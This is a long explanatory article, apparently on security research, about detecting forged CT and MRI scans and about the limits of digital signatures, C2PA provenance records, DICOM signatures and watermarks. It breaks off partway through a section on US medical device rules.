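Investigators have checked photographs for tampering for decades, and some of their best methods rely on traces the camera leaves in the image. Tiny manufacturing flaws make some points on a sensor record slightly too much light and others too little. The resulting pattern identifies the camera like a fingerprint, so a patch of the photograph where the pattern is missing or wrong probably came from somewhere else.

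Software computes each pixel of a CT scan from many measurements, so no pixel corresponds to a single point on the sensor. This computation also reshapes the noise. Mirsky and colleagues tried a camera-fingerprint method on their tampered lung scans and found that it didn't work without modification. Other photographic clues are often missing too. Hospitals usually store scans uncompressed, so there are no compression marks to compare, and medical image collections lack the camera settings that some methods use.

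Grabovski and colleagues took two programs that find pasted regions in photographs and tested them on six sets of tampered CT and MRI scans. One program's AUC ranged from 0.46 to 0.59 and the other's from 0.55 to 0.73, where 0.5 is random guessing. Their own detector, trained to recognise the noise in medical scans, reached 0.81 and 0.91 on the two sets of CT scans with injected tumours. CT noise can therefore help reveal tampering, but a detector has to be trained on CT scans to use it.

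Methods that examine frequencies seem to transfer better. Li, Tan and colleagues retrained six existing detectors on CT slices. The best of them, a frequency-based method called FreqNet, averaged 86.5% accuracy, while ResNet-50, an ordinary image classifier, averaged 62.3%.

### What the benchmarks report

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of test images for comparing detectors. *Toward Medical Deepfake Detection* (Li, Xing and colleagues, 2025) introduces a broad one called MedForensics, with equal numbers of real and synthetic images. The paper's new detector averaged 91.6% accuracy on it. An earlier medical detector, MedNet, averaged only 65.1%, even after retraining on the same images.

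| Study | Images | Forgeries | Main accuracy figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedForensics | 116,000 images of six types, including CT, MRI and ultrasound | Whole images from 12 generators, all used in training | 91.6% |
| CTForensics | 75,990 CT slices | Whole slices and local edits from ten generators, one used in training | 96.01% |
| MedForge | 90,000 chest X-rays, brain MRI images and retinal photographs | Added and removed lesions from ten editing models, all used in training | 99.23% |
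| Raciti and colleagues | Three-dimensional brain MRI scans | Whole synthetic scans from several generators | Over 99% |

Readers can't use the table to rank the detectors, because each figure comes from a different set of forgeries. Even within MedForensics, the new detector's accuracy ranged from 83.4% on X-rays to 98.9% on ultrasound.

Li, Xing and colleagues also compared their detector with three specialists on images from the benchmark. The gastroenterologist scored 68.5%, the radiologist 72.3% and the pathologist 74.1%, while the detector scored between 89.8% and 95.8% on the same images. This is weak evidence about doctors in general, because there was only one specialist from each field. The figures are also slightly odd, because the pathologist judged 50 real and 50 synthetic images, and 74.1% of 100 is not a whole number.

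### Generators that the detector has not met

A hospital won't know which software a forger used, so it needs a detector that recognises forgeries from unfamiliar generators. Many detectors fail at this because they learn the quirks of the generators they trained on.

The CTForensics training set contains 23,000 authentic slices and 23,000 from a single generator, HA-GAN. ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of the HA-GAN test images correctly but scored exactly 50% on four of the other generators, the same as if it had given every image the same label. The paper's new detector did far better, averaging about 95.6% across the generators other than HA-GAN.

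MedForensics is less demanding because its training and test sets contain images from the same 12 generators. Li, Xing and colleagues also tested the detector on 1,000 real retinal images and 1,000 from a new generator, and it was 86.6% accurate. Giving it a few labelled examples from that generator raised accuracy by 2.1 percentage points.

The MedForge detector scored 93.94% after Chen and colleagues left four of the ten editing models out of its training. That score overstates how well it detects forgeries from unfamiliar models, because the test also included forgeries from the other six. If it caught those as reliably as before, it caught only about 87% of the forgeries from the four unfamiliar models. It also flagged about 7% of authentic images, up from about 1% before the change in training.

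Researchers working on ordinary photographs face the same difficulty, and were still trying to solve it in 2026. Cao, Tu and colleagues report that larger training sets alone don't solve it, because they still cover only part of what generators can produce (*Where Detectors Fail*, 2026). Pilavcı, Mallet and colleagues removed noise patterns specific to each source before training, which improved detection of images from unfamiliar generators by an average of 12.6% (*Out-of-distribution AI-generated image detection with zero-phase deconvolution for residual whitening*, 2026). Mu, Sun and colleagues trained their detector without generated images, teaching it only what authentic photographs have in common (*Real-Anchored Complementary Evidence for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection*, 2026).

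Detectors can also perform poorly on scans from unfamiliar machines. Raciti and colleagues trained their detector on scans from one manufacturer at a time, then tested it on a mix of synthetic scans and authentic scans from new machines. Accuracy ranged from 49% to 93% and the AUC from 0.68 to 0.79. In one case the accuracy was 93% but the AUC was only 0.69. An even mix of real and synthetic scans can't produce both figures, so one kind must have greatly outnumbered the other, and the 93% would mostly reflect how well the detector handled the more common kind.

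### Small edits to real scans

Most of the forgeries in these benchmarks are wholly synthetic images. Two of the ten CTForensics test sets are closer to the tampering in the 2019 experiment, because they contain real CT scans in which a model has added or erased a tumour. One set comes from CT-GAN, the 2019 system, and the other from Stable Diffusion, a newer image generator. Each has 1,622 forged slices and as many authentic ones.

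| Detector | CT-GAN edits | Stable Diffusion edits | Average over all ten sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New CTForensics detector | 89.83% | 91.12% | 96.01% |
| FreqNet | 98.46% | 97.93% | 86.51% |
| FerretNet | 76.94% | 96.98% | 78.87% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.00% | 50.00% | 62.31% |

The new detector is the best on average, but the older FreqNet beats it on both sets of edited scans. A hospital worried about tampering would choose the wrong detector if it looked only at the averages.

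The errors are probably almost all missed forgeries. The new detector made no mistakes on four of the other test sets, so it passed every authentic slice there, and the authentic slices in all ten sets come from the same collection. If it also passed nearly all of them in the two edited sets, it missed about 20% of the CT-GAN forgeries and 18% of the Stable Diffusion ones. It did worst on whole slices generated by MedSyn, where its accuracy was 80.75%. If it passed nearly all the authentic slices there too, it missed about 38% of the fakes.

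Li, Tan and colleagues point out that the detector still ranked the images almost perfectly. Its *average precision*, which reaches 100% when every forged image scores higher than every authentic one, was above 99.8% on all three of these sets. The detector missed many forgeries because they scored below the threshold, which the researchers had fixed at 0.5, even though they scored above the authentic slices. Raciti and colleagues found a more extreme case, with an accuracy of 55% and an AUC that rounds to 100%. A better threshold would fix the problem in both cases, but a hospital can't choose one using forgeries it hasn't yet found.

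A more serious reason to doubt the edited sets is that all the authentic slices in CTForensics come from one collection, CT-RATE, while Grabovski and colleagues made the edited scans from another, LIDC. The two collections may differ in their scanners, settings or file processing, so a detector could separate "authentic" from "forged" without using the tumour. Li, Tan and colleagues also shrank every slice to 128 × 128 pixels. In a slice covering a chest 35 cm wide, a nodule 14 mm across, the average size of the fake ones in the 2019 experiment, would span only about five pixels.

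Grabovski and colleagues took both their authentic and their forged CT scans from LIDC, which removes this shortcut. Every method they tested then performed close to chance on the CT-GAN removals, with AUCs from 0.42 to 0.60. They think this is because a removal leaves little odd anatomy and the noise in the altered area hid the remaining traces. Their detectors were trained without labelled forgeries, which may explain part of the gap with CTForensics, but the comparison still gives good reason to distrust the 89.83%.

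This failure is easy to miss in their summary, which gives an average AUC of 0.96 for removals. That number matches the average for the two sets on which their method worked, using the better of two detector versions for each. Including the CT-GAN removals lowers the average to about 0.82.

MedForge has a fairer design in this respect, because its forgeries are edits of images from the same sources as the authentic ones. Its detector did about equally well on removals (99.21%) and additions (99.24%), so removals aren't always harder for software to detect. But most of its ten editing models generate a whole new image even when the requested change is small, so they may leave traces far from the lesion. MedForge also contains no CT scans, so its results don't settle how well detectors work on CT-GAN's forgeries.

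An older result shows how much it helps to know where to look. Solaiyappan and Wen had only 106 tampered CT images, and their deep neural networks were between 43% and 61% accurate on uncropped slices with injected tumours. Accuracy rose to between 95% and 99% after they cropped each image around the known tumour site and added shifted, flipped and rotated copies. A radiologist could direct a detector to a suspicious nodule in the same way, but would have no visible nodule to select if an attacker had removed it.

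### The same detector in a second test

In September 2026, two of the MedForge researchers published a follow-up, *MedForge-RSI* (Chen and Feng, 2026), which retested the same detector without retraining it. On a final set of 2,000 undistorted images, its accuracy was 76.5%. It still caught about 99% of the forgeries, but it also flagged 46.2% of the authentic images. In the original test, it had flagged 89 authentic images out of 10,000.

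Chen and Feng describe the second test as closer to real use, but that doesn't fully explain the drop, because these 2,000 images came from the same held-out part of MedForge as the original test set. The two studies may have prepared the images or run the model differently. The detector's false-alarm rate rose from under 1% to 46% on images from one collection, so a hospital shouldn't assume that a published rate will hold on its own scans.

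The follow-up also tried to improve the detector without retraining it. The system reviewed its own errors on labelled images, kept notes about them and wrote small measuring programs. It adopted a change only if the change passed a test on separate images. Accuracy on the final set rose to 87.9%, and the share of authentic images that it passed rose to 89.3%. The share of forgeries it caught fell to 86.4%. The balance is much better, but the detector still flags about one authentic image in ten.

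Chen and Feng report that in one of their four smaller test sets, 145 of the 200 images came from the pool used to train the detector. A detector may remember such images, so the scores on that set are too high. The overlap makes little difference to the main result. The average over all four sets rose from 75.0% to 84.4%, and without the affected set it rose from 73.7% to 83.3%. The final set had no overlap with the training images.

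Another mistake, a small programming error, did more damage by making the test for proposed changes accept every change in a whole batch of runs. One version of the system finished at 69.5% with the error and 87.0% without it. The 87.0% was partly luck, since the same version scored 76.5% and 74.5% when Chen and Feng repeated the process with different learning images.

### Slices, compression and forgers who adapt

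CTForensics tests single CT slices, although a radiologist reads the whole scan. Li, Tan and colleagues chose slices partly because the output of different generators comes in different forms, and they plan to add whole volumes later. A volume offers extra evidence because a forged nodule has to continue believably from one slice to the next.

Judging slices one at a time also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a scan has 300 slices, and the detector wrongly flags one authentic slice in 1,000. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in an authentic scan would be

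1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

Neighbouring slices look alike, so the errors would tend to cluster and the real figure would be lower. Still, per-slice accuracy can't be used as per-patient accuracy unless somebody has tested the rule that combines the slices.

Copying and compressing an image can erase the faint traces that detectors rely on. Li, Tan and colleagues tested a detector against blurring, cropping, JPEG compression and added noise, and its accuracy fell by an average of 0.99 points. Each kind of damage affected only about half the test images, so the average understates the loss on damaged images. With added noise, overall accuracy was 93.39%, which implies about 91% on the noisy images. The detector's training data also included blurred and compressed images, so those two tests didn't measure how well it handles unfamiliar damage.

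The MedForge detector performed much worse. After Chen and Feng resized images and simulated printing, scanning and screen captures, it classified only 22.1% of the authentic images as authentic, and 58.8% after the improvements. An insurer who received pictures by email and used this detector would wrongly suspect many honest claimants. The problem matters less inside a hospital, where the original file is usually available.

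Benchmarks also don't measure how well a detector works against someone trying to evade it. The researchers made the forgeries beforehand, mostly without a particular detector in mind. A forger who knew which detector a hospital used would have reason to avoid the kinds of forgery it catches, so the published sensitivity is best read as an upper limit on how often the detector would catch that person. Cao and colleagues improved their detector by searching for realistic images that were hard for it to classify, which suggests that an ordinary sample of fakes leaves out many difficult ones. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that people could misuse their published detector to improve forgeries.

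### One real alarm in 400

Suppose, generously, that none of these problems applies and a detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 96%. A hospital uses it on 100,000 scans, of which ten are forged. (Ten is an invented number, since nobody knows the real base rate.) The detector catches 9.6 of the forgeries on average. It also flags 4% of the 99,990 authentic scans, or about 4,000, so only about one flagged scan in 400 is forged.

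The general formula is

share of alarms that are real = (sensitivity × base rate) / [sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)]

In the benchmarks, by contrast, forgeries usually make up a third to two-thirds of the images. If half the images were forged, 96% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

The next table applies the formula to other results. The radiologists' row is only an illustration, because its figures come from Wang and colleagues' study of wholly synthetic chest X-rays.

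| Reader | Sensitivity | Specificity | Forgeries caught, out of 10 | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assumed detector | 96% | 96% | 9.6 | About 4,000 | 1 in 418 |
| Wang and colleagues' radiologists | 45.0% | 92.4% | 4.5 | About 7,600 | 1 in 1,690 |
| MedForge detector, original test | 99.3% | 99.1% | 9.9 | About 890 | 1 in 91 |
| MedForge detector, second test | 99.2% | 53.8% | 9.9 | About 46,200 | 1 in 4,660 |

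Raising the assumed detector's specificity would help much more than raising its sensitivity. Increasing sensitivity from 96% to 100% would catch, on average, less than half of one additional forgery. Raising specificity to 99.9% would cut false alarms to about 100, and one alarm in 11 would be real. At 99.99%, there would be about ten false alarms, and roughly half of all alarms would be real. A hospital could probably work with either level of specificity.

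Current benchmarks are too small to show that a detector has reached 99.99% accuracy on authentic images. If a detector passes all of n authentic images, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, by a standard rule of thumb. Showing a rate below 0.01% would therefore take about 30,000 authentic images with no false alarms. CTForensics has 14,995 in its test set and MedForge has 10,000.

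A large hospital can estimate a detector's false alarm rate better than the benchmarks do. It could run the detector on tens of thousands of old scans from its own archive, presumably almost all authentic, and count how many are flagged. Mu and colleagues set their threshold similarly, using a separate set of authentic photographs, and kept it fixed for every generator. This method controls false alarms without knowledge of the forger's software. However, it doesn't measure how many forgeries the detector will miss, and the hospital would have to repeat the test when it bought a new scanner.

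### Ranking scans for a second check

Staff don't have to treat an alarm as proof of forgery. They can rank scans by the detector's score and check as many of the most suspicious ones as they have time for. In the example, a flagged scan is about 24 times as likely to be forged as a scan picked at random. Doing 4,000 second checks may be manageable if they are quick and automatic. But that is far too many if each check means calling a patient back for another CT scan, and most of those patients would receive extra radiation unnecessarily.

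Ranking also needs a better detector than one might expect. Since the AUC is the probability that a random forgery scores higher than a random authentic scan, the average number of authentic scans ranked above a forgery is

(1 − AUC) × number of authentic scans

With an AUC of 0.99, an average of about 1,000 of the 99,990 authentic scans would rank above each forgery. With an AUC of 0.91, which Grabovski and colleagues achieved on CT scans with tumours injected by Stable Diffusion, about 9,000 would. These are averages, so a few forgeries might still rank near the top. For the CT-GAN removals, where the same detector's AUC was 0.55, the ranking would be almost useless.

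The reply is strongest where forgery is more common. If an insurer examined only disputed claims, and one in 100 of those involved a forged scan, about one in five alarms from the assumed 96% detector would be correct. The insurer could then ask the hospital for the original file of each flagged scan, which would cost little and wouldn't require accusing the claimant of fraud.

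## What digital signatures and provenance records prove

Tamper detectors look for traces that a forger left in a finished image, and they sometimes flag authentic images too. Digital signatures avoid this problem because the device signs the scan when it is new, and anyone who opens the file later can check it against the signature. Mirsky and colleagues call signing by the scanner the best way to detect the tampering they carried out. The check almost never gives a wrong result by chance, but it shows only that the file hasn't changed since someone signed it. Concluding that the patient has a nodule that appears in the scan takes several more assumptions.

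### Signing one scan

Signing uses a pair of linked numbers called keys. The device keeps one key secret, and its manufacturer or owner publishes the other. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making a signature requires the secret key. Nobody knows a practical way to work out a well-made secret key from the public one.

For a CT scan, the process could go like this:

1. The control workstation computes the hash of the new file, h = H(scan).
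2. It combines the hash with its secret key to make a signature, s = Sign(secret key, h), and stores the signature with the scan.
3. Months later, the radiologist's viewing software computes the hash of the file it has received.
4. The software uses the public key to test whether s is a valid signature for that hash.
5. It also checks a certificate to find out whose public key this is.

Suppose someone changes one pixel in the scan from 40 to 41. The picture looks the same, but SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a 256-bit hash, and even the smallest change to the file flips about half of those bits. The old signature doesn't match the new hash, so the check fails. The probability that a changed file would have the same hash by chance is about 1 in 2^256, or roughly 1 in 10^77.

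A signature check fails in the same way whether someone has changed one pixel or erased a tumour, so it doesn't show where the change is or whether it matters. CT scanners often save each slice as a separate file, and signing each file would at least narrow the search to one slice. However, if someone deleted a slice, the signatures on the others would remain valid, so the scanner would also have to sign a list of the slices to make the deletion detectable.

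A forger could make a new pair of keys and sign the altered scan with those. Certificates are meant to prevent this. A *certificate* is a statement, signed by an organisation called a certificate authority, that a public key belongs to a particular device, person or company. The viewing software has a list of trusted authorities and should reject a key that none of them has certified. If a device turns out to be unsafe, the authority can *revoke* its certificate, which means declaring it invalid before it expires.

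### DICOM's own signatures

Part 15 of the DICOM standard has provided for digital signatures for many years. It defines several types, and two matter most for forged scans. With a *creator signature*, the machine that made the image signs it. DICOM (2024) describes this as a lifetime check that nobody has altered the pixels since the image was created, but a machine that supports creator signatures doesn't have to add them. With an *authorization signature*, a technician or physician approves the image after identifying themselves, for example with a login or a smart card. This signature can show that the pixels are the ones that person saw. It will still be valid if a forger added a false nodule before the physician approved the scan.

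A DICOM signature covers only the items in the file that the signer chose to include. If it covers the pixels but not the patient's name, someone could put another patient's name on the scan without invalidating the signature. A viewer that displays only "valid" would hide this, so it should also show which items are signed.

The provisions are also out of date. The 2026 edition of part 15 still allows devices to use the hash functions MD5 and SHA-1, although researchers have shown how to construct two different files with the same MD5 or SHA-1 hash. That is not enough to forge a match for a scan that someone else made, but it is a good reason to stop using both functions. Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptography Update for Digital Signature and Media Storage Security*, propose replacing the old methods. Their draft, which had its first reading in a DICOM working group in March 2026,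 also updates the certificate format, because most certificate authorities and software no longer support the one in the standard. A hospital that wanted to start signing scans under the current text could therefore have trouble getting a suitable certificate.

Under the current draft by Zhang, Ge and colleagues, a product could support the new signatures without being able to check the old ones, which they list as an open question. Since hospitals keep images for years, some signatures might outlast the software that can check them. The date on a signature can also be false. DICOM lets a signer attach a certified timestamp from an outside service but doesn't require one, and without it anyone who holds the key can enter any date.

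### C2PA

The best-known system for ordinary photographs and video is C2PA, a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. It defines a *provenance record*, which is signed information about a file's origin and edits. This record, called a manifest in the standard, contains a hash of the file and statements such as "a camera captured this image" or "an AI tool changed this area".

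When someone edits a signed photograph, the editing program can add a new manifest that refers to the earlier one. After several edits, the manifests form a linked history, which *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) calls a provenance graph. The C2PA standard for these manifests is now a draft international standard. Viewing tools use a trust list to determine whose signatures to accept, and C2PA maintains a second list for the services that certify when a file was signed (C2PA, 2025).

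According to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), the first consumer camera with C2PA was a Leica, in October 2023. In May 2026, Canon began offering its own system, aimed at news organisations, for two camera models (Canon, 2026).

### From "signed" to "true"

Suppose a viewer reports a valid signature on a scan that shows a nodule, and the radiologist concludes that the patient has one. Even if she reads the image correctly, her conclusion depends on these premises:

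1. The scene in front of the sensor was real.
2. The device signed the data at capture, before anyone could change them.
3. The key stayed secret, and the device used it only on its own recordings.
4. The record includes every later edit.
5. The viewer checked the signature properly.

Signatures can keep forgeries out of a hospital only if people treat a missing signature as a warning. Otherwise, a forger can remove the signature.

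The scene can be false while everything else works, as when a healthy brother takes the patient's place in the scanner. The usual objection to signed camera images is that someone could photograph a screen. Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, reply that modern sensors are sensitive enough to reveal signs of this. That may be true, but someone still has to notice the signs, and signatures were supposed to remove the need to look for visual clues. Staging a CT scan is harder, because it takes a real body or a convincing physical model. Baydili and colleagues note more generally that a message with a verified human source can still be wrong.

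### The gap between the sensor and the signature

In most signing devices, the sensor passes its data to a separate chip, and either that chip or a later program signs the data. Someone who can feed false data into the connection between the sensor and the chip gets a genuine signature on a forgery. Cardes and colleagues prevented this by putting the sensor and the signing circuit on the same piece of silicon.

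Their prototype also limits when a recording could have been made. Just before recording, it reads a newly published number from a public ledger. It includes that number in the first hash, so the signed data must be newer than the number. The system then publishes the signature on the ledger, so the data must be older than the publication. Each later hash includes the previous one, which exposes missing or reordered blocks. The researchers used the prototype to show that they had recorded electrical signals from heart muscle cells in a dish between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021.

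The prototype hashed the data as they arrived, in blocks of about ten seconds, and computed each signature in under half a second, even on an old type of chip. Cardes and colleagues calculate that a modern chip could sign 60 blocks a second, enough for every frame of a live video. But their prototype doesn't generate its own secret key, so they know the key and could sign false data themselves. A commercial version would need to generate its key on the chip and prevent anyone from reading it.

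CT is a difficult case for this approach. A signature made in the detector would cover the raw X-ray measurements, but the radiologist reads an image that software computes from them. The image has a different hash, so the detector's signature can't verify it directly. A hospital could keep the signed measurements and recompute the image if someone disputes it. Otherwise the control workstation has to sign the finished image, and malicious software there could alter the image before signing.

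### Nikon withdraws its certificates

In August 2025 Nikon released an update that let its Z6 III camera sign photographs under C2PA. Nikon described the service as mainly for media organisations and others who need a high level of trustworthiness. On 4 September, eight days after the release, the company confirmed that a flaw in the camera's software made it possible to get the camera's signature on images it had not taken.

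The photographer Adam Horshack, who discovered the flaw, demonstrated it with an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane that carried a valid Nikon signature. Nikon suspended the service and told customers that it would invalidate every certificate issued since the launch, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). Nikon said it would announce when the service resumed, but there is no public sign yet that it has.

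The camera's secret key doesn't seem to have leaked, but the camera used it to sign data it hadn't recorded. Trusting a signature therefore means assuming both that the key stayed secret and that the device signs only what it records. *Media Integrity and Authentication*, a Microsoft study (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), describes a similar weakness in personal computers. Hardware can often stop a key from leaving the machine, but it does much less to stop an unauthorised program on that machine from using the key.

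Honest photographers also lost out. Nikon told them that the credentials on photographs they had already taken "cannot be used as proof of provenance". This was harsh but hard to avoid, because the signature on a real photograph was no different in kind from the one on the pug image. If a hospital discovered a similar flaw in a scanner, it might have to stop relying on the signatures on every scan made since the last software update, even if all the scans were genuine.

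The withdrawal also took effect slowly. As PetaPixel explains, suspending the service stopped new users from getting certificates, but a camera that already had one could keep signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon's online service.

### What the checking software checks

Revoking a certificate helps only if viewing tools check for revocations, and the available tools didn't do so by default at the time of Nikon's revocation. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) found that the C2PA standard makes this check optional for privacy reasons. They date Nikon's revocation to November 2025. More than six months later, an Adobe tool still reported the camera's signature on an AI image as valid. Another tool reported it as invalid, and neither mentioned the revocation.

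Their other tests found that checks could accept altered files and reject authentic ones. They could replace the certified timestamp on a signed image without the viewing tool detecting the change. Google's Pixel 10 Pro phone leaves a photograph's location outside the signed part of the file, so they could also insert a false location and keep a valid signature. An authentic image from the Arizona Secretary of State passed the check in January 2025 but failed a year later, although the file hadn't changed. Some signed files stop passing partly because certificates expire. Medical archives would face this problem constantly, since a scan may matter again when the patient comes back years later.

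Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that C2PA doesn't yet give the guarantees needed for reliable use, and they advise against relying on it for legal evidence. Young and colleagues believe a valid C2PA record can give high confidence about a file's history, and they point to a certification programme for C2PA products that began in 2025. Golaszewski and colleagues object that this programme relies largely on what companies report about themselves. Microsoft helped found C2PA, so it has an interest in the standard's success.

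The two studies disagree less than they seem to. Young and colleagues reserve their highest confidence for media that a company both generates and signs in a secure data centre, and they say a conventional offline camera can't provide it without protected hardware. A hospital scanner and its workstation, which many people can access, are more like the camera than the data centre. Some of the faults can be fixed. The Pixel 10 Pro and version 2.3 of the standard incorporate a few of Golaszewski and colleagues' suggestions, though version 2.4, from April 2026, addressed none of their remaining concerns.

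### Edits that mislead although the record is accurate

A manifest contains statements by whoever signed it, and the signature doesn't make them true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) notes that someone can strip a file's manifest and attach a new one with different statements. If the new signer is on the trust list, the file will pass verification.

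An accurate record can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe an attack in which someone uses an AI tool to make a trivial change to an authentic photograph. The manifest correctly records that AI modified part of the image, but a crude viewing tool labels the whole picture as AI-generated, and people dismiss it as fake. Something similar could happen by accident in radiology, where software often uses AI to reduce noise. If the viewer displayed the same label for noise reduction as for a generated nodule, radiologists would soon learn to ignore it. Young and colleagues recommend showing which region changed and, where possible, a small copy of the original. A radiologist could then see at once whether an edit had touched a suspicious spot.

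### When the signature is missing

Screenshots, format conversion and most uploads to websites remove C2PA records, so an authentic photograph can easily lose its record. Most photographs never had one. The International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets technical standards for news media, checks images from news sites for C2PA data. Of 6,845 images in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials*, only 15 (0.22%) had a record as of July 2026, so an editor who treated a missing record as a warning would have suspected the other 6,830. Six of the 15 records carried OpenAI's signature, and none carried a camera maker's.

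How much suspicion a missing signature deserves depends on how many authentic files have one. Let b be the base rate of forgery and a the share of authentic files with a valid signature, and suppose that forged files never have one. The probability that an unsigned file is a forgery is then

b / [b + (1 − b) × (1 − a)]

In the earlier example, ten of 100,000 scans were forged. If a, the share of authentic scans with a valid signature, were as low as in IPTC's sample, about one unsigned scan in 10,000 would be forged, which is practically the same as the rate among all scans. If a were 99%, about one unsigned scan in 100 would be forged, and at 99.99% it would be one in two. Signing only some scans therefore does little to expose forgeries, and most of the benefit comes when a hospital has dealt with nearly all the authentic scans that lack a valid signature.

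A single hospital could have all its new images signed sooner than the internet could, since it knows which scanners it owns and can require all of them to sign. But it would still receive scans on discs from other clinics, and its archive would still contain images from before it started signing.

### Do hospitals sign their scans?

Hospitals seem to rarely sign medical images, although nobody appears to have published a recent survey. In 2019, Mirsky and colleagues reported that some suppliers of image archives offered DICOM signatures, but that they had never seen the signatures used. MedCrypt's *Why Secure DICOM is Poorly Accepted* reports that hospitals and suppliers have made surprisingly little use of DICOM's security features, though it doesn't focus on signatures. MedCrypt sells security for medical devices, so it has a reason to emphasize the problem.

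More recent evidence supports the same view, but not conclusively. In July 2026 Wang and colleagues were still recommending that clinics and researchers adopt signatures, hash checks and records of image transfers, which suggests that these were not yet routine. The obsolete certificate format in the DICOM standard also suggests that few people have been trying to get new certificates. But Zhang, Ge and colleagues worry about how to treat decades of old signatures, so some products must have been making them.

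There is even less sign of C2PA in hospitals. The cameras that support it are made for journalists and consumers. A hospital that wanted to sign its scans would more naturally use DICOM signatures, because its equipment already works with DICOM files.

Buying scanners that can sign wouldn't be enough. Mirsky and colleagues advise hospitals to make sure the certificates are valid and the radiologists' viewing software checks the signatures. The Nikon case is a good reason to test this, for instance by giving the software a harmless file signed with a revoked certificate and seeing whether it flags the file.

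### Compression, anonymisation and permitted edits

Hospitals have good reasons to change image files. They may compress a scan to send it to a specialist, or remove the patient's name before giving it to researchers. Either change breaks a signature that covers the whole file. Compressed DICOM images may also be stored in fragments, and Zhang, Ge and colleagues repeat the DICOM standard's warning that dividing an image into fragments differently can invalidate its signature, even if the picture stays the same.

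The simplest solution is to keep the signed original and treat every other version as a copy. That works well for treatment, because a radiologist in the same hospital can usually open the original. It doesn't help a researcher who isn't allowed to see the patient's name, or an insurer who has only the compressed copy.

Another option is to leave the changeable parts unsigned. If a hospital signed the pixels of a scan but not the patient's name, the signature would still be valid after the scan was anonymised. However, a forger can change whatever the signature leaves out, as Golaszewski and colleagues showed with the location on the Pixel photograph. They suggest using additional signatures for information that someone may need to remove later. For example, a hospital could sign the name and the pixels separately, then delete the name and its signature together. But the two signatures would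 need to be linked, or a forger could combine one patient's signed name with another patient's signed scan.

A signed edit history, as in C2PA, handles compression better. The archive would sign a statement that it had compressed the scan with hash h₁ to produce the file with hash h₂. Anyone with the compressed file can check that the archive made this statement, but without the original scan they can't check that it is true and must trust the archive. A forger who controls the archive can sign "compressed" on a file from which someone has also erased a tumour.

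A *zero-knowledge proof* could remove the need for that trust. It proves mathematically that a statement is true without revealing the private information behind it. *ZK-IMG* (2022) applies the idea to photographs. The person who edits an image produces a proof that the new version results from a particular edit to an original with a valid camera signature, and the viewer can check the proof without seeing the original. For an anonymised scan, the proof could show the researcher that the editor removed the name and changed nothing else, without revealing the name. *Soft Redaction of Image Provenance via Zero-Knowledge Proofs* applies such proofs to C2PA records, so a publisher could hide a detail in the record and still prove something about it.

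Making these proofs takes far more computation than signing. VerITAS, a system from 2024, needed minutes to prove an edit to a 30-megapixel photograph, though checking the proof took less than a second. A large CT scan has about five times as many data points. Waiting several minutes would be acceptable for a research archive that prepares scans overnight, but much less so for an emergency department.

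The proof is also only useful if the list of permitted edits is sensible. Cropping is harmless in most photographs, but cropping a chest scan can remove a tumour. The proof would correctly show that the image is a crop of a genuine scan, but the reader would still be misled. For medical images, the list should probably be very short.

### Watermarks and protective noise

A *watermark* is a signal hidden in the image itself, so it can survive some operations that strip a signature from a file. Young and colleagues distinguish *fragile* watermarks, which break under mild changes to the image, from *robust* ones, which withstand many changes and usually carry a code that leads to a provenance record.

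A fragile watermark is more useful than a robust one for a tampered scan. Mirsky and colleagues note that a broken watermark can show where the change is, which an ordinary signature can't do. A robust watermark might survive the erasure of a nodule and lead the viewer to a record of the original. This helps if the viewer compares the two images, but it is dangerous if the viewer takes the watermark as proof that the image is intact.

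Young and colleagues studied how well signed records, watermarks and *fingerprints* (approximate hashes that stay similar after small edits) work together. They identified 60 possible combinations of results, 20 of which could give the viewer high confidence in the file and its record. All 20 depended on an exact match with the hash in a signed C2PA record. The watermark helped recover that record when someone had stripped it from the file. Young and colleagues also cite research showing that skilled attackers can remove robust watermarks almost perfectly with little damage to the image.

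Hospitals have an extra reason to be cautious about watermarks, which slightly alter the picture. In 2019 Mirsky and colleagues found no medical products that used watermarks and suspected this was due to fear of harming the diagnosis. *Improving authenticity and provenance in digital biomarkers* argues that watermarks could be worthwhile for health data such as heart-rate or voice recordings, because the embedded information stays with the data when people copy it.

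MITS-GAN, a 2024 system, added faint noise to CT scans, designed to disrupt CT-GAN, the forging model from the 2019 experiment, and leave visible faults in any forgery. This is a defensive use of adversarial perturbations, which other researchers have used to mislead diagnostic models.

| Method | What a check can establish | After lawful compression | Effect on the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature on the whole file | Nobody has changed the file since signing | The check fails | None |
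| Fragile watermark | Whether and roughly where the image changed | The check may fail | Slight |
| Robust watermark | Which record the image belongs to | The watermark usually survives | Slight |
| Protective noise | Nothing, since it only aims to spoil the forgery | The noise may weaken | Slight |

Protective noise is the weakest of these for a hospital. It leaves nothing to verify, so a radiologist who sees a scan that looks clean can't tell whether the noise worked or the forger used a model that it doesn't affect. Noise tuned to one forging model may do little against newer ones. The hospital would also need to test whether the noise affects diagnostic AI. The main advantage of a signature over both protective noise and tamper detectors is that it doesn't depend on which software the forger used.

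### What US medical rules require

Medical rules require data integrity in general terms and leave the choice of method largely to manufacturers and hospitals. In 2022 Congress added section 524B to the main US law on medical devices. Manufacturers seeking permission to sell a device it covers must provide "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells.

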